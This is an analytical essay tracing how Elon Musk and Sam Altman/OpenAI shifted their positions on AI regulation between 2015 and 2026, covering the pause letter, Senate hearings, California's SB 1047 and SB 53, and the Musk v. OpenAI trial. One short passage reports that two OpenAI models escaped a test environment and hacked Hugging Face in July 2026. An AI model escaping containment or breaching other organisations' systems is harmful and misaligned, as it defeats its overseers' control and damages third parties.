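
Some of the requests were reasonable. A law that delays a safety fix is badly drafted, and a program that suggests wording for a job advertisement does not decide who gets the job. The argument about GPT-3 is less convincing. Accepting it would have left most of the duties with the customer, and a recruitment company that rents a model cannot see how OpenAI trained it or correct what it learned. OpenAI answered that its own precautions were "industry-leading". Daniel Leufer of Access Now, another campaign group, objected that the company had said no when legislators proposed making such precautions a legal minimum.

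TIME contrasted OpenAI's lobbying with Altman's public calls for regulation, which is a little unfair because OpenAI sent the white paper eight months before the Senate hearing, when Altman was not publicly asking for a licensing agency. His criticism in London is better evidence of a conflict, because it came eight days after his testimony. Even so, someone could want a licence for a future superintelligence and still think a particular law on chatbots is badly written. Altman's 2015 posts were also about future systems, and he had no chatbot to sell then.

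The more damaging detail in Perrigo's report may be a remark about the June 2022 meeting from an unnamed Commission source, who said, "OpenAI did not tell us what good regulation should look like." Altman had published five proposals for regulation seven years earlier. By this account, his company's staff told officials who were drafting a law which rules worried them but did not propose any of their own.

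## How do Musk's 2023 positions compare with those of 2017?

In 2023 Musk wanted much the same agency as in 2017, one that would learn about AI before regulating it. His position on a pause changed more. In 2017 he told the governors that regulators should hold back every company until they were convinced AI was safe. In March 2023 he signed a call for a pause of a stated length that would limit what companies could train. By July he thought a pause was unrealistic, and he had launched his own AI company.

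### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), a letter dated 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, asked all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers. If the laboratories could not arrange it quickly, governments "should step in and institute a moratorium". Other research could continue. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit.

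The signatories also listed the minimum that they thought developers and policymakers should set up:

- regulators dedicated to AI
- tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power
- watermarks and similar methods of identifying synthetic material and tracing leaked models
- auditing and certification
- liability for harm that AI causes
- public money for safety research
- institutions able to cope with economic and political disruption

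Musk had publicly asked for the first of these and for something like the second, which he called "insight". The audits and research funding are closer to Altman's 2015 posts.

Musk had no part in writing the list. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), its staff wrote the letter in consultation with AI experts such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and the other signatories heard of it only when the institute asked them to sign. In an interview with CNBC (2023) on 16 May, Musk said that Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the institute, had wanted his signature. "I knew it would be futile," he said, but he wanted to go on record as recommending a pause. His signature is therefore good evidence that he still favoured a pause, but not of how he thought one should work.

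The GPT-4 limit made it fairly clear which systems the pause covered, whereas Musk's 2017 remarks had not made clear which systems they covered. But rivals could not apply the limit exactly, because OpenAI had not disclosed how much computation it used to train GPT-4. The institute suggested using a computation threshold as a proxy for "more powerful", but gave no figure. A regulator could have required OpenAI to disclose the amount it used, but laboratories pausing voluntarily could not.

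The fixed period was less of an improvement. Musk's 2017 pause would have lasted until regulators were satisfied, whereas a six-month pause could have ended before anybody had made AI safer. The institute admitted that the measures on its list would take longer than six months. The signatories wanted systems that followed the new protocols to be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", but that phrase only sets how sure people must be that a system is safe, without defining "safe". A jury can apply the phrase because the law defines the crime, but no law defined a safe AI system.

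Musk had argued in Providence that a company cannot hold back while its competitors go on, so he wanted regulators to step in. The signatories appealed to the companies first. The institute believed that the laboratories would like to pause, and that a joint public commitment would relieve the pressure to compete. But in the hypothetical race between two firms, each gained by breaking a promise to pause, so someone would have had to check on the laboratories and punish any that cheated. Fortune (2023) pointed out that the signatories did not explain how anyone would verify the pause. No government ordered a pause, and no leading laboratory announced one.

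### Insight, then the industry's opinion

At the start of March 2023, before the letter, Musk told Tesla's investors that "we need some kind of, like, regulatory authority" to make sure AI development served the public interest (Mollman). In an interview with Tucker Carlson of Fox News, broadcast on 17 and 18 April, he said he wanted an agency to begin with a group that would learn about AI, ask the industry for its views and then propose rules (Duffy and Maruf).

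Consulting the industry was a new step in Musk's plan. American agencies normally have to invite comments from companies and the public before they make a rule, but Musk seems to have wanted the companies' agreement as well. According to the Fox account in RICentral's *Musk on AI regulation*, the leading companies would accept the rules that the agency drafted. In September he said that the agency would hear the industry's objections and ultimately reach "sort of a consensus", which would become law (Fox Business' *Musk says AI industry needs a ‘referee’*). In 2017 he had expected most AI companies to "squawk" and wanted to regulate them anyway. If an agency waits for consensus, the companies that object most can delay the rules.

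On 12 July, at the launch of his company xAI, Musk discussed regulation with two members of Congress, Ro Khanna and Mike Gallagher. He suggested that policymakers spend a few years learning about AI before moving to oversight, and that an industry body like the Motion Picture Association would be useful (NBC San Diego's *Musk Discusses His New Company XAI, ‘Superintelligence,’ and China*). The association represents the big film studios and helps run the American film ratings, which the industry introduced in 1968 partly to keep the government from censoring films, and which no federal law requires. A similar body for AI would be very different from the FAA, which Musk had cited to the governors because people don't trust manufacturers to police themselves.

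His timetable also conflicts with his prediction, in the same discussion, of superintelligence within five or six years. If officials studied AI for three years and then took as long to make a rule as the FAA did after the Buffalo crash, they would finish in about seven and a half years, after the predicted date.

Musk's most concrete idea of 2023 was a way for the government to cut off electricity to data centres in an emergency. He told Carlson that this might be wise, and that there should probably be "some kind of hardware off switch" in case software commands stopped working (Halon (2023), in *Elon Musk warns of AI's impact on elections, calls for US oversight*). He admitted that he had no precise answer. A power switch would be much easier to build than a reliable test of whether a system is safe, but it would help only if officials noticed the danger in time, they knew which data centres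 to shut down, and the program had not already copied itself elsewhere.

### The Senate forum

On 13 September, Chuck Schumer, the Senate's majority leader, held a closed forum on AI with three colleagues, including Todd Young, who had helped introduce the FUTURE of AI Act in 2017. More than 60 senators came to listen to about 20 guests, including Musk, Altman, Gates, Pichai and Zuckerberg (Axios' *CEOs tell senators* (2023)). Schumer asked whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI, and everyone raised a hand.

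Agreement was easy because the question did not specify what the rules would be. Roll Call's *There’s consensus, not details, on AI regulation, Schumer says* (2023) reported that opinions differed on a proposal by Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley for a new federal agency. Hawley had been sceptical of agencies when he questioned Altman in May.

Musk told reporters afterwards that AI needed a referee, "just as you have a referee in a sports game", a comparison he had also made to Lex Fridman in 2019. The comparison suggests a weaker regulator than the FAA, which must approve an airliner's design before it carries passengers. A referee applies rules written by others and mostly calls fouls after they happen. Asked about Congress, Musk said it was "not yet" ready to take on the job.

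### Bletchley Park and Rishi Sunak

Britain held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Representatives of 28 countries attended, and the United States, China and the European Union were among those that signed its closing declaration. After the summit the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, interviewed Musk in front of an audience in London. The quotations here come from the transcript in Skeptic.

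Musk repeated the referee comparison and said he agreed with all but about 1 per cent of the regulations his companies faced. He warned that AI was growing at least five times more capable every year, and Sunak asked whether governments could build up expertise fast enough. Musk answered that even without firm rules or the power to enforce them, "simply having insight" and being able to alert the public would be "very powerful". Sunak replied that he hoped "we can do better than that".

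In 2017 Musk presented insight as the stage before oversight, and in 2023 he saw value in it even if no oversight followed. This is a reasonable second-best, since public warnings can embarrass a company into changing course. But his own figures are a strong reason to want oversight too. If AI became five times as capable each year, officials who studied it for three years before acting would be writing rules for systems 125 times as capable as those they started with.

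Musk had also changed his mind about China. In Providence he dismissed the worry that regulation would drive companies abroad and did not address laboratories already operating there. He now told Sunak that unless China was "on board with AI safety", the effort was largely moot. He said China was willing, citing his conversations with its leaders that year and its presence at the summit. Gallagher, who chaired the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, had been much more doubtful in July. He feared that China would not slow down even if it took Musk's warnings seriously, and that Xi Jinping would use AI to tighten his control. China did sign the Bletchley declaration, which didn't limit what any country could build.

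Musk also told Sunak that he had a "slight bias" towards open-source AI, which anyone can download, because people can at least see what is going on. He conceded that a model is mostly "inscrutable numbers". This preference is hard to reconcile with his 2018 comparison of AI to nuclear warheads, and with strong regulation of any kind, because an agency cannot recall a model once thousands of people have copies.

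### The two years side by side

| | 2017 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Model for the regulator | The FAA | The FAA and FDA in April, a film industry association in July, a referee in the autumn |
| Order of work | Insight, then rules | Insight, then the industry's opinion, then rules |
| Systems covered by a pause | AI in general | Those more powerful than GPT-4 |
| Length of a pause | Until regulators are convinced that AI is safe | At least six months |
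| Who orders it | Regulators | The laboratories, or governments if they fail to |
| Who is bound | "All the teams in the game" | All laboratories, with China's cooperation essential |
| Test of safety | None | None, though the letter sets a standard of proof |
| Agency's powers | To hold companies back | Not specified |

Musk's comparison with aviation was stronger in 2023 than in 2017. He told Carlson that half a dozen or more federal agencies might have to approve a rocket launch before SpaceX could get a licence. Musk did not go on to propose a licence for training the most powerful AI, though the comparison would have led naturally to one. Altman asked the Senate for such a licence a month later.

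Musk was also less gloomy in 2023. He told CNBC that AI would probably make life much better, and that he hoped the chance that it would destroy humanity was small, though it was "not zero". This is a better argument for precaution than the one he gave the governors, because people can accept it without believing that disaster is likely.

### Pausing rivals and founding xAI

The main objection to Musk's call for a pause is that he was starting a competitor to the companies he wanted to stop. He had incorporated X.AI in Nevada on 9 March 2023, about two weeks before the date on the letter. In mid-April the Financial Times reported that he was hiring researchers and seeking investors, and he told Carlson that he would create a rival to ChatGPT called "TruthGPT". Two days after the July launch, he said that xAI was "definitely in competition" with OpenAI (McBride and Metz, 2023, *Elon Musk asks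 why there’s no ‘massive evidence of aliens’*). On 3 November, the day after his conversation with Sunak, he announced that xAI would release its first model to selected users and described it as in some respects "the best that currently exists" (Fortune, 2023).

At the trial in April 2026, OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt asked Musk why he had not disclosed his new company when he signed the letter. Musk replied that it was "just an open, non-binding letter" with hundreds of other signatories. TechYes' *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, a copy of The Verge's coverage, reports the exchange but wrongly says the letter came before the company. Musk's answer is weak, because people reading a letter that asked some companies to stop would want to know that a prominent signatory was about to compete with them.

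The pause would also have barely slowed xAI. The company had not trained a model in March 2023, and when it released its first, Grok, that November, the model scored below GPT-4 in xAI's own tests. xAI could have worked through all six months without exceeding the limit, while OpenAI held off training anything more powerful than GPT-4. But the pause would probably have done OpenAI only modest harm, since Altman said the company was not about to train GPT-5.

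In its counterclaims, OpenAI (2025) alleged that Musk wanted to seize the technological lead "not for humanity but for Elon Musk". His signature on the letter is poor evidence of such a plan, because he expected the pause to fail and so could hardly have counted on gaining from it. He had also been calling for regulation since 2014, including while he co-chaired a laboratory that regulation would have slowed.

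Musk explained at the July launch that he would pause the most advanced AI if he could, but that this did not seem realistic, so he would try to "grow an AI in a good way" (NBC San Diego). This is consistent with his race argument, since a person can reasonably ask for a rule that binds everyone and compete until it takes effect.

The same reasoning led Altman to propose OpenAI in 2015. Musk told CNBC that he had created OpenAI as an open-source nonprofit because Google was the opposite and the profit motive could be dangerous. He called himself "a huge idiot" for not securing control of OpenAI, which later set off the rush to develop AI that he now wanted to pause. He controlled xAI, but unlike the original OpenAI, it was a for-profit company. It was a public benefit corporation, so its directors also had to consider a stated public purpose.

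Musk's plan for making AI safer at xAI was to build one that was "maximally curious" and "maximally truth-seeking". He thought such a machine would favour humanity because a universe with people in it is more interesting than one without. He preferred this to programming in a morality, because someone would have to choose whose morality to use and the machine might invert it. The argument is weak, since a biologist may find mice fascinating and still keep them in cages. A curious machine would also have reason to acquire more computers and energy for learning, which is why Bostrom fears machines with almost any goal.

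### A warmer reception

In 2017 Musk's warning led one governor, John Hickenlooper, to suggest a working group, while another, Doug Ducey, immediately objected. In 2023 Musk addressed more than 60 senators and had an interview with a prime minister. He said the Senate forum might go down in history as important to the future of civilisation (Axios' *Musk, other tech giants agree legislation needed to regulate AI* (2023)).

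Senator Elizabeth Warren complained that senators at the forum had to sit and "ask no questions", so Musk was challenged less there than he had been by Ducey. DatacenterDynamics described Sunak as "star-struck", and The Spectator Australia's *Elon and Rishi's unseemly love-in* (2023) asked why a prime minister was inviting a foreign billionaire to shape his country's rules. The criticism of Sunak's manner was fair, but Sunak wanted more regulation than Musk was asking for.

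ChatGPT probably explains most of the change in how Musk's proposals were received. They had become milder but not much more detailed, so better arguments are unlikely to be the reason. Altman went from being ignored to being welcomed in the same years, with a quite different proposal. In 2015, he and Musk apparently struggled to find people to sign their joint letter calling for regulation, whereas the pause letter had more than 1,100 signatures within days of its release and over 30,000 by September, according to the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023). Musk told Sunak that people he had warned in earlier years "never really had any experience with AI".

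The institute credits its letter with starting the global conversation about AI risk. The letter got attention, but it came four months after ChatGPT and was a response to GPT-4. Warnings from prominent scientists that spring also mattered, and they too were partly a response to the new models. Musk's audience had also changed. In 2017 he addressed state governors, who could not create a federal agency, whereas in 2023 he spoke to senators and a prime minister, who had the power to act.

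The British government did act on the part of Musk's request that he had always put first, that government gain insight into AI. Rose Law Group Reporter's *Arizona Governor Doug Ducey questions Musk over creation of new rules statement* quotes his 2017 complaint to the governors that "Right now the government doesn't even have insight". At Bletchley, Sunak launched an AI Safety Institute to test new models, and leading companies agreed that governments should help to test them before release. The companies' cooperation was voluntary, and the institute had no power to stop a release.

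Congress did less. The senators behind the September forum held eight more that autumn and published a policy roadmap in May 2024. They backed $32 billion a year for non-military AI research and development, the figure the National Security Commission on AI had proposed in 2021. They did not call for a new agency to regulate AI.

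## Did their support hold when concrete laws were proposed?

Congress passed no law on powerful AI after the 2023 hearings, so California tried to write one. OpenAI opposed the state's first bill, while Musk supported it. By autumn 2026, OpenAI was again asking for binding rules, and Musk's company was still fighting one of California's rules in court.

### California's SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024 to cover the largest AI models. According to a California State Assembly analysis, developers would have had to write a safety protocol before training a model and be able to shut the model down. Before release, they would have had to assess its risks and add reasonable safeguards, subject to third-party audits. The bill would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, and it would have set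 up a state Board of Frontier Models ("frontier" models are the most capable of their time).

Altman had asked the Senate for much of this in May 2023, including safety standards, independent audits and a public body to oversee them. The bill was milder than his request in one respect, since it would not have required any company to get a licence.

On 21 August 2024 Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener to oppose California's AI safety bill. In the letter, OpenAI (2024) supported the aim of safe development but argued that only the federal government should regulate frontier models. Kwon wrote that chemical, biological and nuclear risks were matters of national security, that a state agency would compete with the federal government for scarce experts, and that companies might leave California. Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill",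 according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024).

Kwon's best point was about expertise. Testing whether a model could help someone make a nerve agent may take classified knowledge that a state board would lack. A preference for federal rules also fit Altman's record, since he had asked for a US agency in 2015 and 2023. But the three bills in Congress that Kwon named as having OpenAI's support would not have required OpenAI to do anything. They would have given the federal government's AI Safety Institute a basis in law, provided researchers with computing power, and funded AI education. Kwon's warning about companies leaving was weak, because Wiener's bill applied to companies that did business in California wherever they had their offices.

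Two former OpenAI researchers, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, criticised the company's opposition in a letter, DailyAI reported in *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI’s opposition to AI safety bill* (2024). They pointed out that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but opposed it now that there was a real bill. Dario Amodei, who had read the drafts of Altman's 2015 posts, was by then running Anthropic. On the same day as Kwon's letter, he told the governor that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

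Musk announced his support for the bill on 26 August, calling it "a tough call" but writing that California "should probably pass" it (Fortune, 2024). He also wrote that he had advocated AI regulation for over 20 years, but the public record shows only about half that. Another Fortune (2024) article described his support as unexpected. His own company, xAI, was then building a very large data centre in Memphis, and its next models would probably have crossed the threshold at which the bill applied. The bill would also have applied to OpenAI, which he had sued three weeks earlier.

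Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" before protecting the public, which is the argument for proactive regulation. But he objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

### What OpenAI asked of Washington in 2025

In October 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order that made companies report to the government when they trained the largest models. Kwon's letter praised the order. Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, in January 2025. That March, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, sent the new administration the company's proposals.

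Lehane (2025) suggested that AI companies work with the Commerce Department on a "purely voluntary and optional basis", sharing what they knew about risks and letting officials test their models. In return, they would get protection from liability and from state laws on the security of frontier models, and he gave SB 1047 as an example. He counted 781 AI bills in the states that year and acknowledged that only Congress could override them.

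Seven months earlier, OpenAI had argued that the federal government, rather than the states, should regulate frontier models. Now it wanted the federal government to block state regulation and impose no requirements of its own. A belief in national rules explains the letter to Wiener but not Lehane's proposals.

Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025. According to the Tech Policy Press transcript, Ted Cruz of Texas asked him how harmful it would be to create "a heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI". Altman answered, "I think that would be disastrous." When the witnesses were asked whether the government's standards agency needed to set standards for AI, the other three said yes. Altman said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful."

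Cruz's question invited that answer, and opposing heavy-handed European rules is compatible with wanting a licence for a few extremely powerful systems, but Altman did not draw that distinction. He told Brian Schatz of Hawaii that self-regulation was not enough and that some policy was good, but added that "as I've learned more about how the world works", he had become more afraid that policy would go too far.

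Altman's written statement, *Testimony of Sam Altman* (2025), makes the change harder to explain. In it he was confident that AI would reach AGI "during President Trump's time in office", which ends in January 2029. In 2023 he had told senators that he meant the licence for systems approaching AGI, not for the models of the day. By his own forecast, those systems were now at most a few years away. Yet the statement proposes neither a licence nor an agency, and most of its requests are about chips, energy and data centres.

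Altman gave competition with China as his reason, and circumstances had changed. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model that Lehane rated "at best on par" with several American ones, and Lehane wrote that the American lead was not wide and was narrowing. Altman's 2015 answer to worries about foreign rivals depended on a "huge head start". If the lead had shrunk to nine months, a licence that took six months to obtain would have used up most of it. But Altman had also warned at the 2023 hearing that China could catch up, and he had still wanted the agency.

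The other obvious change was the president. Comparing the two hearings in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, thezvi guessed that Altman was representing his business and fitting in with the mood. Goldman (2025) described Altman's audience as "largely friendly and deferential" in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S*. Two weeks later the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1.

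### A narrower California law

Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53. It required large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people were in imminent danger. It also protected employees who reported risks. According to the California State Assembly analysis, legislators narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns. They dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and raised the revenue threshold for large developers to $500 million a year.

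On 11 August, while the bill was pending, OpenAI wrote to Newsom without naming the bill. Lehane (2025), in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, asked California to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The European code is a fair substitute for state law because it tells companies how to meet the binding duties of the AI Act. A federal agreement is a much poorer substitute because such agreements were voluntary, so a company could have escaped a state law by signing a contract whose terms it had helped to negotiate.

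Newsom signed SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed, on 29 September 2025. The law lets the state accept federal incident-reporting rules in place of its own, a small part of what OpenAI wanted.

In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, claimed that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its own published framework called for. OpenAI denied this (Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026)). Nobody could have made this complaint under the voluntary arrangement that Lehane had proposed a year earlier.

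### Testing without permission

In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order asking companies to voluntarily give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. Altman went to Washington that week to argue that the arrangement should remain voluntary. According to Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals* (2026), he opposed proposals to require government approval before a model's release and wanted Congress to give the Commerce Department more money and scientists for testing.

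The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* called this a careful distinction. The first system lets officials learn what a model can do, and the second also lets them stop its release. Musk had explained the same difference, between insight and oversight, to Tesla's investors in 2017. Altman had asked for both in 2023.

On 2 June, OpenAI had also published a blueprint for a federal law, which the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* examines provision by provision. Dean Ball, who co-wrote the paper on entity-based regulation, thought it sensible for a civilian agency to run the tests mostly in the open. Trump's order made the process classified, and Ball feared that secret testing might turn into a compulsory permit system (thezvi, in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*).

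Something like that happened within days. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) concluded that the result was a licensing system in practice. It was a poor version of the one Altman had described to the senators. The agency he proposed would have applied known standards, with outside experts checking the results, but companies in June 2026 had no published test to pass.

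### After the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. No law required OpenAI to disclose the break-in, because the models were still in development. In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had "once opposed" (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). It wanted developers to monitor models during training and testing for behaviour that could bypass another organisation's security (Engadget, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) directly connected the request to the break-in.

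Altman's 2015 safeguards, such as air-gapped computers, were meant for this stage of the work, but OpenAI had gone eleven years without asking for a law that required them. It asked for a law on development only after an accident. Musk had complained to the governors about this kind of reactive regulation, though OpenAI moved much faster than the car makers had over seat belts.

OpenAI went further on 9 September, when Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for mandatory national rules based on what a model can do, including common tests, independent assessment and incident reporting. He wanted the rules to apply only to the few laboratories with the most capable systems. He also wanted international standards for when development "should slow or stop", even if this held back progress in capabilities. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national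 AI safety rules before it adjourns* described the proposal as close to a system that European officials had just agreed to scale back.

The September proposals resemble Altman's 2023 proposals, except that Lehane did not ask for licensing. He also dropped the demand that the federal government override the states. He wrote that states should "fill the vacuum" until Congress acted, and he endorsed four more California bills. They covered independent assessors, AI auditors, chatbots for teenagers and the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. He admitted that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of them, and said it had reconsidered after the recent jump in AI's abilities.

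He was less candid about the past, writing that OpenAI "has supported" SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, a similar law. OpenAI supported SB 53 only after it had passed. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was a founding donor to Leading the Future, a political committee that picked the RAISE Act's sponsor, Alex Bores, as its first target when he ran for Congress. The donation was Brockman's, not the company's, but legislators could hardly have ignored it.

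### xAI against two states

Another California AI law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data. xAI sued to block it in December 2025, arguing that the law violated its right to free speech and would force it to reveal trade secrets (Insurance Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026)). In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued, finding that xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry (Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026)). xAI appealed, and the two sides were still filing arguments that summer (Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta*).

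On 9 April 2026 xAI also sued Colorado over its AI Act, which was due to take effect on 30 June and required developers and users of AI to guard against discrimination in decisions such as hiring. In its complaint, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sues Colorado Over AI Anti-Discrimination Law* (2026), xAI objected to having to "embed the state's preferred views into the very fabric of AI systems". It also claimed that Colorado was regulating commerce outside its borders (Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*). The US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side on 24 April. Three days later a magistrate approved an agreement between xAI and the state that put the dispute on hold, and the legislature then replaced the act (McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked*). EPIC, a privacy group, noted that the new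 version leaves out many of the provisions xAI had challenged, so the suit may be moot.

Neither law deals with the danger Musk had warned about. A person can believe that AI might end civilisation and still think a state should not police a chatbot's views. Musk had likewise supported one kind of regulation while opposing another when he asked the governors for an AI agency and, on the same day, complained to some of them about car-dealer laws. xAI made the same distinction in July 2025, when it agreed to sign the safety chapter of the European code of practice but rejected the rest, calling the copyright provisions an overreach.

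xAI's suit against California's AB 2013 is harder to excuse. Musk had told Rishi Sunak that "simply having insight" into AI companies would be very powerful, even without enforcement. The law requires only a modest amount of insight, and xAI objected to providing any. Musk could answer that he meant insight for a regulator, and that a public summary also informs rivals. But offering to show the data to state officials in confidence would have fitted that argument better than suing to block the law.

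### What the trial settled

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI reached a jury in Oakland in the spring of 2026. He argued that Altman and Brockman had betrayed the nonprofit he had helped found. Axios reported that he testified that AI would be safe only if its builders were not trying to profit from it, and that he later acknowledged that xAI was a for-profit company. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, challenged Musk's image as "the paladin of safety and regulation". Musk replied "Why would it be a card?" when Savitt asked about OpenAI's "safety card", a document that reports a model's risks and tests.

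Josh Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, described the February 2018 meeting at which Musk told staff he was leaving. Achiam thought Musk meant to race towards AGI because Musk feared what others would do with it. When Achiam objected that this was unsafe, Musk called him a "jackass". Achiam, whose account as a witness appears in KTVU's *Live updates*, has more than $50 million at stake in OpenAI. If his account is accurate, Musk was proposing to speed up AI development seven months after he asked the governors for regulators who could slow everyone down.

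OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, six months after he asked the Senate for a licensing agency, and he was back within days. Helen Toner, a member of that board, testified that its concerns were about "his honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Altman denied trying to deceive the board and said he felt bad about the misunderstandings. Toner's complaint that he resisted oversight is relevant to how he would have treated a regulator, because the founders had once planned a safety board as their own check on the company.

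On 18 May, the nine jurors in Musk's case against OpenAI took less than two hours to find unanimously that he had sued too late (Michigan Public (2026)). Their role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding and dismissed his claims. The jurors did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose (Fortune (2026)). Musk said he would appeal. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* observed that neither side had given a reassuring account of how anyone should govern AI.

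### Who gains from a licence?

The economist George Stigler set out the classic theory of regulatory capture in 1971, arguing that industries often seek regulation because it can keep competitors out. Musk cited car makers and tobacco companies, which wanted weak rules, but a large firm may also want strict rules if they hurt its rivals more.

The simplest way for this to happen is through a fixed cost. Suppose, with invented figures, that a licence costs every AI company $10 million a year in tests, lawyers and paperwork, and that each makes a 15 per cent profit on its sales.

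| | Large firm | Small firm |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly sales | $10 billion | $50 million |
| Profit without the licence | $1.5 billion | $7.5 million |
| Cost of the licence | $10 million | $10 million |
| Cost as a share of sales | 0.1% | 20% |
| Profit with the licence | $1.49 billion | A loss of $2.5 million |

The small firm closes. If its customers move to the large firm, the large firm gains $7.5 million a year, which is less than its own $10 million compliance cost. If two such firms close, it gains $15 million and is $5 million a year better off than without the rule. A company in that position could ask for the licence in public, complain about the burden in private and still profit from the rule.

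An exemption for small firms prevents most of this. If the rule applies only to firms with sales above $500 million, the small firms pay nothing and the large firm simply loses $10 million. Lehane made the same point in his 2025 letter to Newsom, asking California to spare small developers from requirements that "larger companies are in a better position to bear".

The exemption Altman proposed in 2023 depended on a model's capability, not the company's sales, so it would not have helped a new firm trying to catch up with OpenAI. Delay would cost such a firm far more than paperwork. If it spent $1 billion a year and had nothing to sell until it got a licence, a six-month wait would cost $500 million, fifty times the yearly cost in the table. OpenAI could keep selling its current model while it waited for permission to release the next.

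Two well-known researchers accused the industry of seeking this kind of advantage in October 2023. Andrew Ng, who had co-founded Google's AI research team, Google Brain, told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large companies were stirring up fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI. He thought burdensome licensing would crush innovation. Yann LeCun accused Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei of attempting regulatory capture through corporate lobbying. LeCun was not a neutral judge, because he worked for Meta, which gave its models away and had a lot to lose from licensing, but he could still have been right.

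Later research found more worry about the opposite kind of capture. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). The experts were mainly concerned that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or rules that favoured some goals over others. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems officials work on. The paper does not measure how much influence companies had, but the experts' concerns fit OpenAI's conduct in 2024 and 2025 better than Ng's charge does, since a company that wanted licensing to shut out rivals would not have called prior approval disastrous.

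Altman's defenders can also reply that his request for a regulator predates his company. That is evidence that he sincerely supported the idea, but it is weaker evidence about the details, which suited OpenAI in both 2023 and 2026. In 2026, OpenAI asked for a duty to monitor models in training shortly after introducing such monitoring itself.

A proposal can be good even if its supporters are self-interested. Aviation companies had commercial reasons to press for the 1926 safety law, but licensing pilots was still a good idea. It is sensible to judge a rule by what it would do and whom it would bind. In 2023, a legislator could have accepted Altman's audits and dangerous-capability tests, used a revenue threshold as well as a capability one, and set a deadline for officials to decide on each licence. Those choices would have addressed most of Ng's objection, whatever Altman's motives were.

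### Three readings of the record

The two men's motives still matter for predicting what they will support next. They may have believed throughout in overseeing powerful AI, followed their commercial interests, or held sincere views that gave way under competition. The table checks each explanation against the main facts.

| Conduct | Steady conviction | Commercial interest | Conviction that yielded to competition |
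|---|---|---|---|
| Altman asks for a regulator, 2015 | Fits | Does not fit; he had no laboratory | Fits |
| Altman asks for a licence, 2023 | Fits | Fits, if the licence held back rivals | Fits poorly; OpenAI was already racing |
| OpenAI opposes SB 1047, 2024 | Fits only as a preference for federal law | Fits | Fits partly; the bill bound American rivals too |
| OpenAI wants voluntary testing and no state rules, 2025 | Does not fit | Fits | Fits |
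| OpenAI asks for mandatory rules, 2026 | Fits | Fits partly | Does not fit; competition had not eased |
| Musk asks for a pause while co-chairing OpenAI, 2017 | Fits | Does not fit | Fits |
| Musk supports SB 1047, 2024 | Fits | Fits partly; it also bound OpenAI | Does not fit; xAI was racing hard |
| xAI sues California, 2025 | Fits poorly | Fits | Fits |

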